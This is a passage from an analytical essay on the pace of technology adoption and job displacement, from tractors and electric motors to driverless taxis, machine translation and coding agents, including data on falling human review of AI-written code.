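Inventors had working mechanical reapers in the 1830s, but American farmers bought few of them until the 1850s. In 1966, the economic historian Paul David argued that reapers spread as farms grew, because a reaper was worth buying only above a threshold acreage of grain. A reaper cost the same on any farm but saved labour on every acre. To use invented figures, if a reaper cost $20 a year to own and saved 50 cents an acre, the threshold would be 40 acres.

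Alan Olmstead objected in 1975 that farmers didn't have to own a whole reaper. He showed that they often owned machines jointly or hired a contractor who had one, according to the summary of the dispute in Gross (2017), *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*. Two farmers with 20 acres each could share the $20 machine and break even. Reapers were also improving, and having one might lead a farmer to take on more land. Olmstead's objection is strong against a threshold based on the size of each farm, but it doesn't explain why adoption was slow, beyond the early machines' defects.

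The same question applies to the tractor, for which there is better data. Ford's Fordson of 1917 was the first big commercial success. American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920, and that number had fallen by 88% by 1960. Researchers who calculated how large a farm had to be for a tractor to pay generally concluded that farmers adopted tractors too slowly. Sally Clarke, for example, put the threshold in the Corn Belt at 100 acres and found that only about half of the farms above it had a tractor in 1929, which she blamed on a shortage of credit.

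Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, dispute that farmers were slow to adopt tractors. Horses needed more labour than tractors did, so the choice between them depended on wages. Farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. The quality of the average tractor also more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while its price hardly changed. Given these wages, prices and qualities, a standard model of a profit-maximising farmer reproduces the S-shaped spread of the tractor without any delay in adoption. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model predicts about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s.

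The model's fit is less impressive than it sounds, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose its parameters to match the numbers of horses and tractors in 1910 and 1960, and adjusted productivity so that farm output always matched the data. The real test is the years in between. The model does well on tractors there, but its horses disappear too quickly after 1940. It also takes the quality of tractors as given, so it can't explain why good ones took so long to arrive.

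Gross answers that question for the Corn Belt. Early tractors sat low and had fixed wheels, so they would have crushed growing corn. A 1922 study found that tractors could do 77% of the field operations for common grains but only 38% of those for row crops. A corn farm still needed four to six horses for the jobs a tractor couldn't do, and five or six horses could run the whole farm without a tractor. The tractor therefore replaced almost no horses, even though it could do more than a third of the work. This is an example of premise 3, with corn cultivation as the weak link.

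International Harvester started work on a general-purpose tractor around 1919. In 1921 its executives voted to end the funding, and only a special fund set aside by the company's president kept the project going. The tractor, called the Farmall, had high clearance and adjustable wheels and went on sale in 1925. Rivals copied it, and by 1940 general-purpose tractors made up over 90% of the main manufacturers' tractor output. Tractors spread fastest in wheat counties from 1925 to 1930 and in corn counties from 1930 to 1940.

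Gross estimates that tractor adoption in the Midwest would have been about a quarter higher in 1930 if early tractors had spread as fast in corn country as in wheat country. He also doubts that credit was the main obstacle, because farmers in the Dakotas were among the leading buyers in the 1920s despite a collapse in wheat prices and widespread foreclosures.

Horses and tractors worked on the same farms for many years. Olmstead and Rhode, in *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, attribute this largely to the limits of early tractors. When they treat the shift to tractors as a decision about when to replace worn-out capital, they find that it came far sooner than most historians thought. The number of horses is a late indicator of that decision, because a farmer who has stopped replacing horses still owns them for years. Employment can lag in the same way. A firm that has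 decided to do without clerks may begin by leaving vacancies unfilled, so recruitment falls well before employment does.

### Factories built for steam

Power companies opened central stations in the early 1880s, yet electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and only about half by around 1920. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) made this the standard example of a technology that spreads slowly because the systems around it have to change first.

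A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through long shafts and belts. Owners who simply replaced the engine with an electric motor saved a little fuel. Giving each machine its own motor brought much larger gains, because machines could then stand in the order of the work, in a light single-storey building, and a worker could stop one without stopping the rest. But that required a new factory, and few owners would demolish a sound one, so the change came gradually as old plants wore out and new industries built new ones. American manufacturing productivity then grew unusually fast in the 1920s.

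The full benefit therefore arrived about forty years late, and then quickly. In this case firms did delay after the technology had become useful, but it is hard to call the delay a mistake. Adopting the technology became profitable later for owners who had a working steam plant to replace than for owners starting from nothing.

The table gives dates for the three best-documented cases. For tractors, it uses the fall in horse and mule numbers after 1920, which measures the replacement of the old method more directly than the number of tractors does.

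| Technology in the US | Working machine | 10% | 50% | 90% | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial telephones (AT&T) | 1889 | 1920s | 1930s | After 1940 | An inaccurate early switch, a business built around operators, then small towns |
| Tractors in place of horses | 1917 | 1920s | 1940s | About 1960 | Low wages, and early tractors that couldn't work row crops |
| Electric motors in factories | 1880s | 1900s | About 1920 | After 1929 | Sound old factories that owners didn't want to rebuild |

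### Cash machines and hybrid corn

Some innovations spread far more easily. Hybrid corn gave farmers a better crop from seed they could plant much as before. Manuelli and Seshadri calculate from older estimates that it took between 4 and 12 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption. Vaccines and antibiotics also spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century, and Feigenbaum and Gross point out that doctors didn't have to reorganise their work to use them.

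The cash machine, which banks first used in the 1960s, took over one of a bank teller's tasks but couldn't open an account or sell a loan. Each American branch then needed fewer tellers, but banks opened more branches, and the total number of tellers didn't fall for decades. The cash machine is the usual example of automation that doesn't harm employment. Telephone operators are a good reason not to generalise from it, because the telephone dial took over the main task of their job.

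In India, however, banks replaced tellers with cash machines quickly. A preliminary analysis by Manuelli and Seshadri attributes much of this to the falling price of the machines relative to wages. They see the same pattern in diesel locomotives. An American manufacturer first built one in 1924, but railways mostly bought them in the 1940s and 1950s, after the engines had improved and wages had risen.

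### What the broad samples show

The cases above are famous partly because they were slow, so larger samples are a useful check. Manuelli and Seshadri cite one study of 21 innovations, which took 15 years on average to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual users. They also cite a study of 265 innovations, most of which took between 15 and 30 years. The last column of the table below shows the largest five-year rise in adoption that such figures imply, assuming an S-shaped (logistic) curve.

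| Innovation | Years from 10% to 90% | Rise in the fastest five years |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn, fastest estimate | 4 | 88 percentage points |
| Hybrid corn, slowest estimate | 12 | 43 points |
| Average of 21 innovations | 15 | 35 points |
| Diesel locomotives | 25 | 22 points |
| Upper end for most of the 265 innovations | 30 | 18 points |
| Steam locomotives | 54 | 10 points |

On such a curve, adoption rises by 50 percentage points within five years only if going from 10% to 90% takes ten years or less. At that pace, an occupation would halve in five years if every user that adopted an agent removed the workers who did the task and demand stayed the same. The average innovation spread somewhat too slowly for this, but hybrid corn shows that a technology that fits existing practice can spread fast enough.

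Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured a different delay in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010): the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Across 15 technologies and 166 countries, the delay averaged 45 years, but it was shorter for newer technologies. Because the average measures arrival in a country, and many of the countries were poor, it is weak evidence of how fast American firms would use something that American companies already sell. The trend towards shorter delays is more relevant, and supports the expectation that agents will spread faster than tractors did.

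The speed of adoption also depends on profit. Stokey (2018), in *Technology Diffusion*, reviews 12 industrial innovations and finds that profitability, the cost of adoption relative to a firm's assets, and differences between industries together explain most of the variation in speed. This complicates premise 5, because a firm saves almost nothing by switching right at the reliability threshold. If firms respond to profit as they did in Stokey's cases, most will switch only after agents have gained roughly another nine of reliability. At the pace implied by METR's data, that adds one or two years, after which adoption speeds up because waiting has become expensive.

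The evidence on technical jumps is about machines rather than their users. After their 2018 review, the AI Impacts researchers found many more jumps, including ten that each brought over a century of progress in some measure. But they were looking for such events, and most of the technical trends they examined were smooth most of the time. Even gradual technical progress can displace workers suddenly. The automatic telephone switch improved gradually for decades, and then most of a city's young operators lost their jobs in one night.

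National averages can hide sudden local job losses. During the 1920s, the number of telephone operators grew by a third nationally, even as the occupation collapsed in towns where cutovers had just taken place. Hanson and Scholl's finding of steady job automation in the US up to 2019 is sometimes taken as evidence that automation is always gradual, but it is also a national average and could hide similar collapses.

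### Would software agents be any faster?

Agents avoid some of these delays. AT&T had to build a machine for every exchange and put a new telephone in every home, whereas a software company can sell the same agent to a thousand airlines at once. Small users also face less of a barrier, since they can pay for an agent by the task, much as small farmers hired a reaper. A firm that rents an agent can switch to the next version when it appears, while a farmer who bought a Fordson in 1920 still had it in 1926, after the Farmall had come out. The firm does need to test the new version first, and anything it has built around the old one's weaknesses may be wasted.

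The need to redesign the business is harder to avoid. A refund clerk may also calm angry customers, notice faults in the booking system, and remember which travel agency sends forged certificates. If nobody has written these tasks down, the airline may discover them only after the clerk has gone. Feigenbaum and Gross expect AI to spread quickly in narrow, self-contained tasks, such as spotting fraudulent payments, and slowly in tasks that are tied to many others.

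Agents could replace labour faster than the telephone switch did because they can adapt more to existing ways of working. The switch couldn't connect a customer who asked for an exchange by name, so AT&T had to change its numbers, its directories and its customers' habits. An agent can read an ordinary email and use software designed for people, which is what Leopold Aschenbrenner meant by a drop-in worker. A more adaptable agent requires fewer changes from the firm, which makes its adoption more like that of hybrid corn. But it would also have to do the unwritten parts of the job reliably, and nobody has tested whether agents can.

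Rising wages sped up the adoption of the tractor, and the collapse of farm wages in the early 1930s helped to delay it. Similarly, if agents displaced many office workers in a short time, those who remained might accept lower pay, which would give employers who were undecided about automating less reason to do it. The imagined crisis of 2028 leaves out this effect, though it would be weak if an agent could do for a few cents what a clerk does for three dollars.

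AT&T's local companies took two to three years to convert each exchange, even with a tested procedure. If an airline took as long to reorganise its refund desk, the national change could still be sudden, because thousands of firms can prepare at the same time. But for the number of clerks to halve within five years of the threshold, the employers of about half of them would have to commit to the change in the first two or three years, when the savings would still be small and the agents would have hardly any record of working alone.

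## Speech recognition, translation and driverless taxis

Office agents have hardly any record of working alone, but three older kinds of AI have one. Speech recognition, machine translation and driverless cars all learn from examples, and people supervised them for years before letting them work alone. If the threshold argument is right, use of each should have risen sharply once it became reliable enough.

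### Speech recognition

Andrew Ng, who led AI research at the Chinese search company Baidu, predicted that people would use speech recognition much more once it became more accurate. CIO's *Future of mobile, IoT driven by speech recognition* reports a talk in Sydney in which he put its accuracy at about 95%. He said that getting one word in twenty wrong was so annoying that people probably wouldn't use it often. As accuracy rose to between 98% and 99.9%, he expected everyone in the room to go from barely using it "to using it all the time". In a later interview, reposted in Afflictor's *You'll Soon Forget What It Was Like*, he repeated the claim and said that going from 95% to 99% was more than an incremental improvement.

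If speech recognition errors are independent, a twenty-word message contains at least one mistake 64% of the time at 95% word accuracy, 18% at 99%, and 2% at 99.9%. Someone dictating at 95% accuracy has to correct most messages, so typing may be quicker.

It is hard to say when speech recognition passed 99%, because accuracy depends on the recording. Microsoft researchers reached an error rate of 5.9% on recorded telephone conversations, about the same as a professional transcriber, according to the World Economic Forum's *This computer isn't perfect. So it understands speech as well as you* (2017). The software therefore matched people at about 94% accuracy, slightly below the level Ng thought too annoying. The best published system of twenty years earlier got more than 43% of words wrong. The best systems had passed 98% by 2020 on clearly read audiobooks, which are much easier. Noisy rooms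 and overlapping speakers were still difficult, and ZME Science put many commercial services at only 92%.

Use of speech recognition grew quickly but without an obvious jump. Parloff (2016) wrote in *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life* that readers must have noticed large improvements in everyday speech recognition over the previous four years. Surveys by NPR and Edison Research found that the share of American adults with a voice-controlled speaker rose from about a sixth at the start of 2018 to about a third in 2022. People mostly give these speakers short commands, such as setting a timer, and lose a few seconds when a command is misheard. Ng seems to have been right that better accuracy would make speech recognition an everyday tool, but people first adopted it for tasks where mistakes do little harm.

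Transcribers lost work while the software still needed an editor. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 84,000 medical transcriptionists in 2012 and about 57,000 in 2016, a fall of about a third. Speech recognition was only part of the cause, since electronic records and cheaper labour abroad also contributed. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents* (Zhou et al., 2018) examined 217 medical notes and found 7.4 errors per hundred words in the software's drafts, and 0.4 after a transcriptionist had corrected them. About one error in 18 in the raw drafts was clinically significant, or roughly one every 240 words. Hospitals couldn't safely file the drafts unread, but correcting them took less labour than typing the notes from scratch.

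### Translation with and without an editor

Translation agencies made similar savings through post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft, as at Infante's imaginary publisher. Meanwhile, websites began to publish unedited machine translations. In 2014, eBay introduced its own system for translating listings into Spanish. *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2019) found that the system raised American sellers' exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America through eBay by 10.9%.

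The translations were far from perfect, but a clumsy description of a second-hand camera does little harm, and paying a translator to check it could cost more than the profit on the sale. Unattended translation therefore began while reliability was still low, mostly on text that no one would have paid a person to translate. It created considerable value without taking much work from translators.

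The best evidence on translators' jobs is Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes's *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares 695 local labour markets in the United States that took up Google Translate at different rates. Where its use rose by one percentage point more, employment of translators grew by about 0.7 percentage points less. Employers' demand for foreign languages also grew more slowly in those areas. The paper estimates that without machine translation, the country would have gained over 28,000 more translators' jobs between 2010 and 2023.

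An occupation can lose that many potential jobs without shrinking, and the number of American interpreters and translators rose over the period. This pattern looks like the gradual effect of machine-assisted work and unedited machine translation of low-value text. The method has limits, because places that use Google Translate more may differ in other ways that affect translators, and because comparing places would miss a loss that affected all of them equally.

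A later study, *AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023), did look for a threshold. It models an "inflection point" for each occupation, with improvements in AI helping workers before that point and harming them after it. The researchers argued that AI had passed this point in translation but not in web development, then examined both occupations on a large freelancing platform after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. As they expected, translators won fewer jobs and earned less, while web developers did better. Results from two occupations aren't enough to establish the theory, though, particularly as the researchers themselves judged which was past its inflection point.

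In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. Translators who had lost work may have been more likely to respond. Still, the order of events fits a mild version of the threshold argument, in which employment growth slowed first and direct losses followed when machine translation improved again, though neither change was sudden.

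### Taking the driver out

Driverless taxis should be a better test, because they have almost no commercial value while they need supervision. A safety driver, who sits at the wheel in case the software makes a mistake, has to watch the road for the whole journey and costs as much as an ordinary taxi driver. Checking the work takes as long as doing it, so the company saves no labour until it can remove the safety driver.

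Driverless taxis took decades to develop. In 1995, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University let a computer steer a minivan for 98.2% of a drive from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while they worked the pedals. Google started its own project in 2009, and Karpathy recalled in his 2025 interview that he had taken a perfect demonstration ride in about 2014. In 2015, a blind man rode alone through Austin in one of Google's cars. The project became a company, Waymo, which took its first public passengers in the Phoenix area in 2017 with safety drivers aboard. It opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020.

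Karpathy objected that the industry had only moved the person out of sight. Waymo employs people who advise its cars remotely, and Senator Markey's office has questioned how often they were needed. In 2021, an anonymous former operator reportedly said he intervened about 30 times a day. For 2020, Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements, in which a person takes over from the software, over more than 600,000 miles of driving.

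More recent figures suggest that remote help takes little labour. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). The agents advised the cars without steering them, and about half were in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Seventy people on duty around the clock work about 11,800 hours a week. The fleet was driving over four million miles a week, which would take human drivers some 267,000 hours at an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, more than twenty times the agents' hours. This comparison excludes the work of cleaners, mechanics and customer support staff.

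Waymo's cars still need help fairly often. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 remote assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about four for every hundred rides or one every 206 miles. If an agent at the refund desk needed help with 4% of its cases, the airline would count its accuracy as 96% and keep checking everything. Waymo can tolerate frequent stops because its cars can usually detect when they are in difficulty and stop safely while they wait for advice. To remove the driver, Waymo had to make dangerous mistakes very rare, but it could accept a much lower standard for finishing trips without help.

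### Crashes per million miles

Dangerous mistakes by driverless taxis seem to be rare. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares the crashes on those miles, regardless of fault, with the number expected from average human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
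|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury in an intersection crash between vehicles | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear crash | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Almost half of the remaining injury crashes were front-to-rear, a type that includes other drivers running into the back of a Waymo. The peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted an earlier study by Waymo staff that covered 56.7 million miles. The study found similar reductions, of 92% for injuries to pedestrians and 96% for injuries at intersections.

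Waymo produced both comparisons itself, though it uses crashes it must report to the federal government and publishes the data for others to check. The expected number of injury crashes includes an estimate of those that human drivers never report to the police, and the true figure may vary by city. The human benchmarks also leave out freeways. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Deaths are too rare to compare yet. There is roughly one death for every 80 million miles driven on American roads, so average drivers would have caused only three or four over the distance Waymo's cars covered.

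### How use grew

Ridership didn't jump when Waymo removed the driver. Two and a half years after opening its driverless service in Phoenix, Waymo was giving 10,000 rides a week. The figures in the table come from eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, Waymo, and the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026).

| Date | Rides a week | Rides a week added per month since the previous row | Doubling time since the previous row |
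|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | | |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 10,000 | 5 months |
| February 2026 | over 400,000 | 15,000 | 15 months |
| May 2026 | 500,000 | 33,000 | 9 months |

Use of Waymo's driverless taxis grew 25-fold in less than two years, but from a tiny base. eWeek calculated that Waymo would reach a million rides a week by early 2026 if it kept growing at that rate, but it reached a little over 400,000. Even half a million rides a week is only 26 million a year, and Uber handled more than 400 times that many rides and deliveries worldwide in 2024.

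Waymo's mileage grew in a similar way. Its cars averaged about 1.2 million driverless miles a month from early 2023 to June 2024, when the total reached 22.2 million, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo safety hub miles crashes robotaxi transparency*. The monthly average was 7 million over the next fifteen months, 15 million in the last quarter of 2025, and 17 million in the first half of 2026. These figures leave out the cities Waymo had entered most recently, so they understate its latest growth.

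In California, growth has become uneven. Hubbard reports a record 357,000 rides a week in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the peak in April. There were 3% fewer rides in the third quarter than in the second.

A telephone exchange switched a whole town to automatic dialling in one night. Taxi passengers did not switch to Waymo all at once, because they could keep using human drivers and many lived where no driverless taxi went. The labour needed for each ride dropped suddenly when Waymo removed the safety driver, as premise 2 implies, but the number of driverless rides then took years to grow.

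### Cars, permits and construction zones

By Waymo's estimates, its cars were already much safer than human drivers when hardly anyone could ride in one. In 2023, after 7.1 million miles, it estimated that they had 85% fewer injury crashes. The current figure, after 38 times as many miles, is 82%. Waymo has since changed its methods and entered harder places, so the software may well have improved even though the figure has not. But if poor reliability had been the main limit on growth, we would expect the cars to have become much safer as their use expanded.

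The number of cars was one limit on how many rides Waymo could give. It had about 300 cars in each of its two main cities in mid-2024, 3,000 in total in February 2026, and 3,800 in May. Each car gave about 19 rides a day in both February and May, so rides grew only as fast as the fleet. But California's third-quarter data show the cars driving 18% more miles than in the second quarter while giving fewer rides, and 48% of those miles had no passenger. Hubbard thinks the fleet may have outgrown demand, or Waymo may have been moving cars into position for new areas.

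Entering a city also takes time. Waymo normally starts with a specialist behind the wheel, then drives without one, carrying only employees at first, then people on a waiting list, and finally everybody. Waymo says the last step alone took from February to August 2026 in Houston. The company was operating in 15 American cities by late October (Hong 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*).

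Regulators can change the permitted area much faster. In August, California approved service across 18 counties, and the area in Waymo's filings grew from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298. The cars' reliability didn't change that day. Rides didn't jump either, because Waymo planned to open the new territory gradually.

Reliability still limits where the cars can go. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025 and suspended them the following May. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) from the federal agency NHTSA, the fault was that cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed, sometimes without recognising them. Freeway rides resumed at the end of July. After more such incidents, California barred the cars from its freeways in November, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. No one was hurt in the closed lanes, according to The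 Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

School buses have been another persistent problem. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 because its cars sometimes set off again while a bus's red lights were still flashing. Most of the violations that federal investigators are now examining happened after the update. Remote staff can't help if the car doesn't detect a problem.

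Cost may be a further limit. Alphabet's division for newer businesses, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that loss is spending on expansion, and the division includes other companies. But although Waymo has passed its reliability threshold on city streets, Alphabet's accounts show no sign that it makes a profit, because even without drivers it has to pay for cars, depots and engineers.

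### Cruise

Waymo's main rival, the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, lost its business after one crash. In August 2023, California allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but still struck her. The car then tried to pull over without detecting that she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

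Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country within days and recalled 950 cars. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

The crash shows that the average harm from an error can be a poor guide to the harm from a particular one, as with the publisher's one libellous sentence in 10,000. Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, but here it caused terrible injuries. Cruise's dealings with the regulator probably mattered a great deal too. Regulators were already worried about its cars blocking fire engines, and Cruise relied more heavily on people than Waymo did. The New York Times reported that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers per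 vehicle, who intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. That count includes people who weren't on duty at the same time, so it isn't directly comparable with Waymo's one remote agent for every 43 cars.

Waymo kept operating in San Francisco, and most of its growth came later. When one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, federal agencies opened investigations, but the service continued. A severe failure can completely reverse one company's deployment without stopping the industry, at least when customers and regulators believe the company's competitors are safer.

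### Where office agents differ

Taxis had to meet such a strict standard because an error can kill somebody. Waymo's cars have an injury crash about once in 1.5 million miles. Counting the empty driving between passengers, that is roughly one for every 180,000 rides, a reliability of more than five nines. The refund desk needs only two. If agents gain a nine every 13 to 22 months, as METR's data imply, they would reach the refund desk's threshold at least three years before the threshold for a task that needs five. The long wait for driverless taxis is therefore a poor guide to office work where errors do little harm, and a better one to medicine or structural engineering.

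Waymo also needs several thousand more cars to double its rides, whereas an agent is easy to copy, so sudden growth is more plausible for agents than it was for taxis. But speech recognition and translation software was just as easy to copy, and its use still spread over years. People used both for one kind of task after another, starting with those where mistakes hardly mattered.

Agents most resemble driverless taxis in how a firm might introduce them. Waymo limited its service to mapped streets and left out freeways until it thought the cars were ready. An airline could start its agent on simple cases and add harder ones later. But it is easier to tell when a car has left the mapped streets than when a customer's email describes a situation new to the agent. Crashes are also hard to miss, and the law requires Waymo to report them. A wrong refund may go unnoticed for months, and most airlines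 don't know how often their clerks make one, so they would have no human error rate to compare with the agent's.

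## What coding agents and business data show so far

Software is the first field in which many people have given agents real work, so it provides the first large test of the threshold argument. It also suits agents unusually well, because a test can reveal a mistake in code within seconds and a developer can usually reverse a bad change, whereas an airline can't easily take back a refund. If agents can work alone in any office job, programming should be among the first.

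### Did agents start working in December 2025?

Andrej Karpathy thinks coding agents crossed a threshold at the end of 2025. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes him as writing that the agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Karpathy's example was a program for analysing video (The Decoder, *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*). He described what he wanted in plain English, and an agent worked for 30 minutes, solved the problems it met and delivered a finished program. He said the project would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

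In *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, another programmer noticed two improvements in coding agents, one in the summer of 2025 and one in December and January. The programmer roughly estimates that agents helped with 20% of their coding in August and about 60% after the second improvement.

Coding agents were already useful as assistants before December. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, using data that end in late December. Those who took up interactive agents, which work alongside a developer, were making 109% more commits (sets of related changes recorded together) five to seven months later. The change in December may have been in how long agents could work without help.

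There is some evidence of such a change. Among people who started using Claude Code soon after its release, the gain in commits levelled off for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The estimate of that rise is based on only about a month of data. Demirer and colleagues also cite an analysis of the coding tool Cursor, which found that users sent agents 44% more messages per week after the late-2025 releases and that the increase was concentrated in complex tasks.

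The monthly numbers of new projects and merged changes on GitHub grew roughly linearly from 2019 to 2024, then began growing faster in early 2025. Growth may have sped up again in December, but developers were already producing much more code by then.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the technical head of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging them into a program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company was keen on AI and didn't limit spending on the tools, so its results are probably better than average.

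The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Merged pull requests per engineer, the measure the company had chosen, rose by a factor of 2.31.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at the level of use reached in April. Two stricter methods gave average gains since adoption of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

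The gain was also gradual. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and doubled after about nine months of use. Developers may have learned to use the tools better, or the tools may have improved. The researchers tried to isolate the effect of each new model, but an invented release date in August 2025 seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. This company's data therefore isn't enough to confirm that output jumped in December.

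The way developers wrote code changed much faster than their output did. The share of pull requests the company labelled AI-authored rose from near zero before the target to about 90% in April, most steeply after the release of Opus 4.5. If agents had been able to do the whole job, a change that large should have far more than doubled output.

Spending rose fastest. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the average developer's monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose by about 70%. The tool's cost per pull request therefore rose from under $2 to about $19. An AI company's revenue from such a customer would have grown twentyfold while the customer's output less than doubled, so a jump in AI companies' revenue would be weak evidence of a jump in what their customers produce.

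### Fewer people read the code

Data from the same company show unusually clearly how a firm can come to check less of its code. The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of human reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to about 84%. These figures imply that the number of pull requests no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

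Human review also became more superficial. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

Premise 2 predicts that a firm will stop checking once agents make few enough mistakes, but this company reduced checking because it had more code than its people could read. The break-even rule can accommodate this. An hour of review costs more when every reviewer already has a queue, and a higher checking cost lowers the reliability at which stopping is worthwhile. Agents can therefore lower the threshold just by producing more work.

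He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers weren't unusually likely to follow AI-authored work with a bug fix. Neither measure would reveal undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in three years, so we can't tell whether the company stopped checking at the right time or has accumulated errors it doesn't know about.

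Public projects show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. By the end of the study period, at least 17% of pull requests contained traces of AI-written code. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such traces, the same share as in early 2024. They typically reviewed a smaller share of those with traces, by about 8 percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, so a small number of very active people may account for most of it.

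The paper calls one group of contributors "fleet operators", which suggests that they run many agents at once. People reviewed less than 30% of their pull requests, down from about 50% in early 2024, so this group worked with less supervision than most even before agents existed.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that project members closed most pull requests that people wrote with AI without explicit review. They approved such work from occasional contributors faster and with less scrutiny than work from core members. A firm following the break-even rule would be more careful with contributors it knows less well, unless their changes were small or harmless.

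### From code to finished software

Coding tools have increased the amount of code far more than the number of products. The table shows Demirer and colleagues' estimates of the combined effect for three generations of tools: automatic completion, interactive agents, and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

| What developers produce | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
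| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the numbered versions of a program that people can install, rose by only 30%, as weak-link theory predicts if people still have to review the changes and decide when the product is ready. The table suggests that extra code is a poor substitute for the human work at each later stage. The researchers put the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy.

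The 30% figure leaves out any contribution from agents that work alone, because those agents can't publish releases. It is also based only on the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tools. But people often adopt a new tool when they are starting a busy period, which would make the tool's effect look too large. For comparison, developers who adopted Docker, a popular non-AI tool, made 23% more commits in the long run.

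Extra software that people use is even harder to find. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more mildly on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. But the total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. These figures exclude software that companies write for themselves, where agents may have helped more.

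The human bottleneck is moving, however. Agents that work alone raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, so they help more with pull requests, the later stage. If agents could also review changes and prepare releases reliably, the remaining human steps might disappear quickly, and the output of finished software would then grow much faster than it has so far. We can't tell from the study how soon that might happen.

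### Supervised agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers use agents far more heavily than the developers at He's company. The median researcher used agents only modestly in January 2026, but by mid-August was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The agents' total running time was less than the researchers' working time until June, but by mid-August it was 3.1 times as long.

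Those agents still needed supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that, during the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents needed more steering on more complex tasks.

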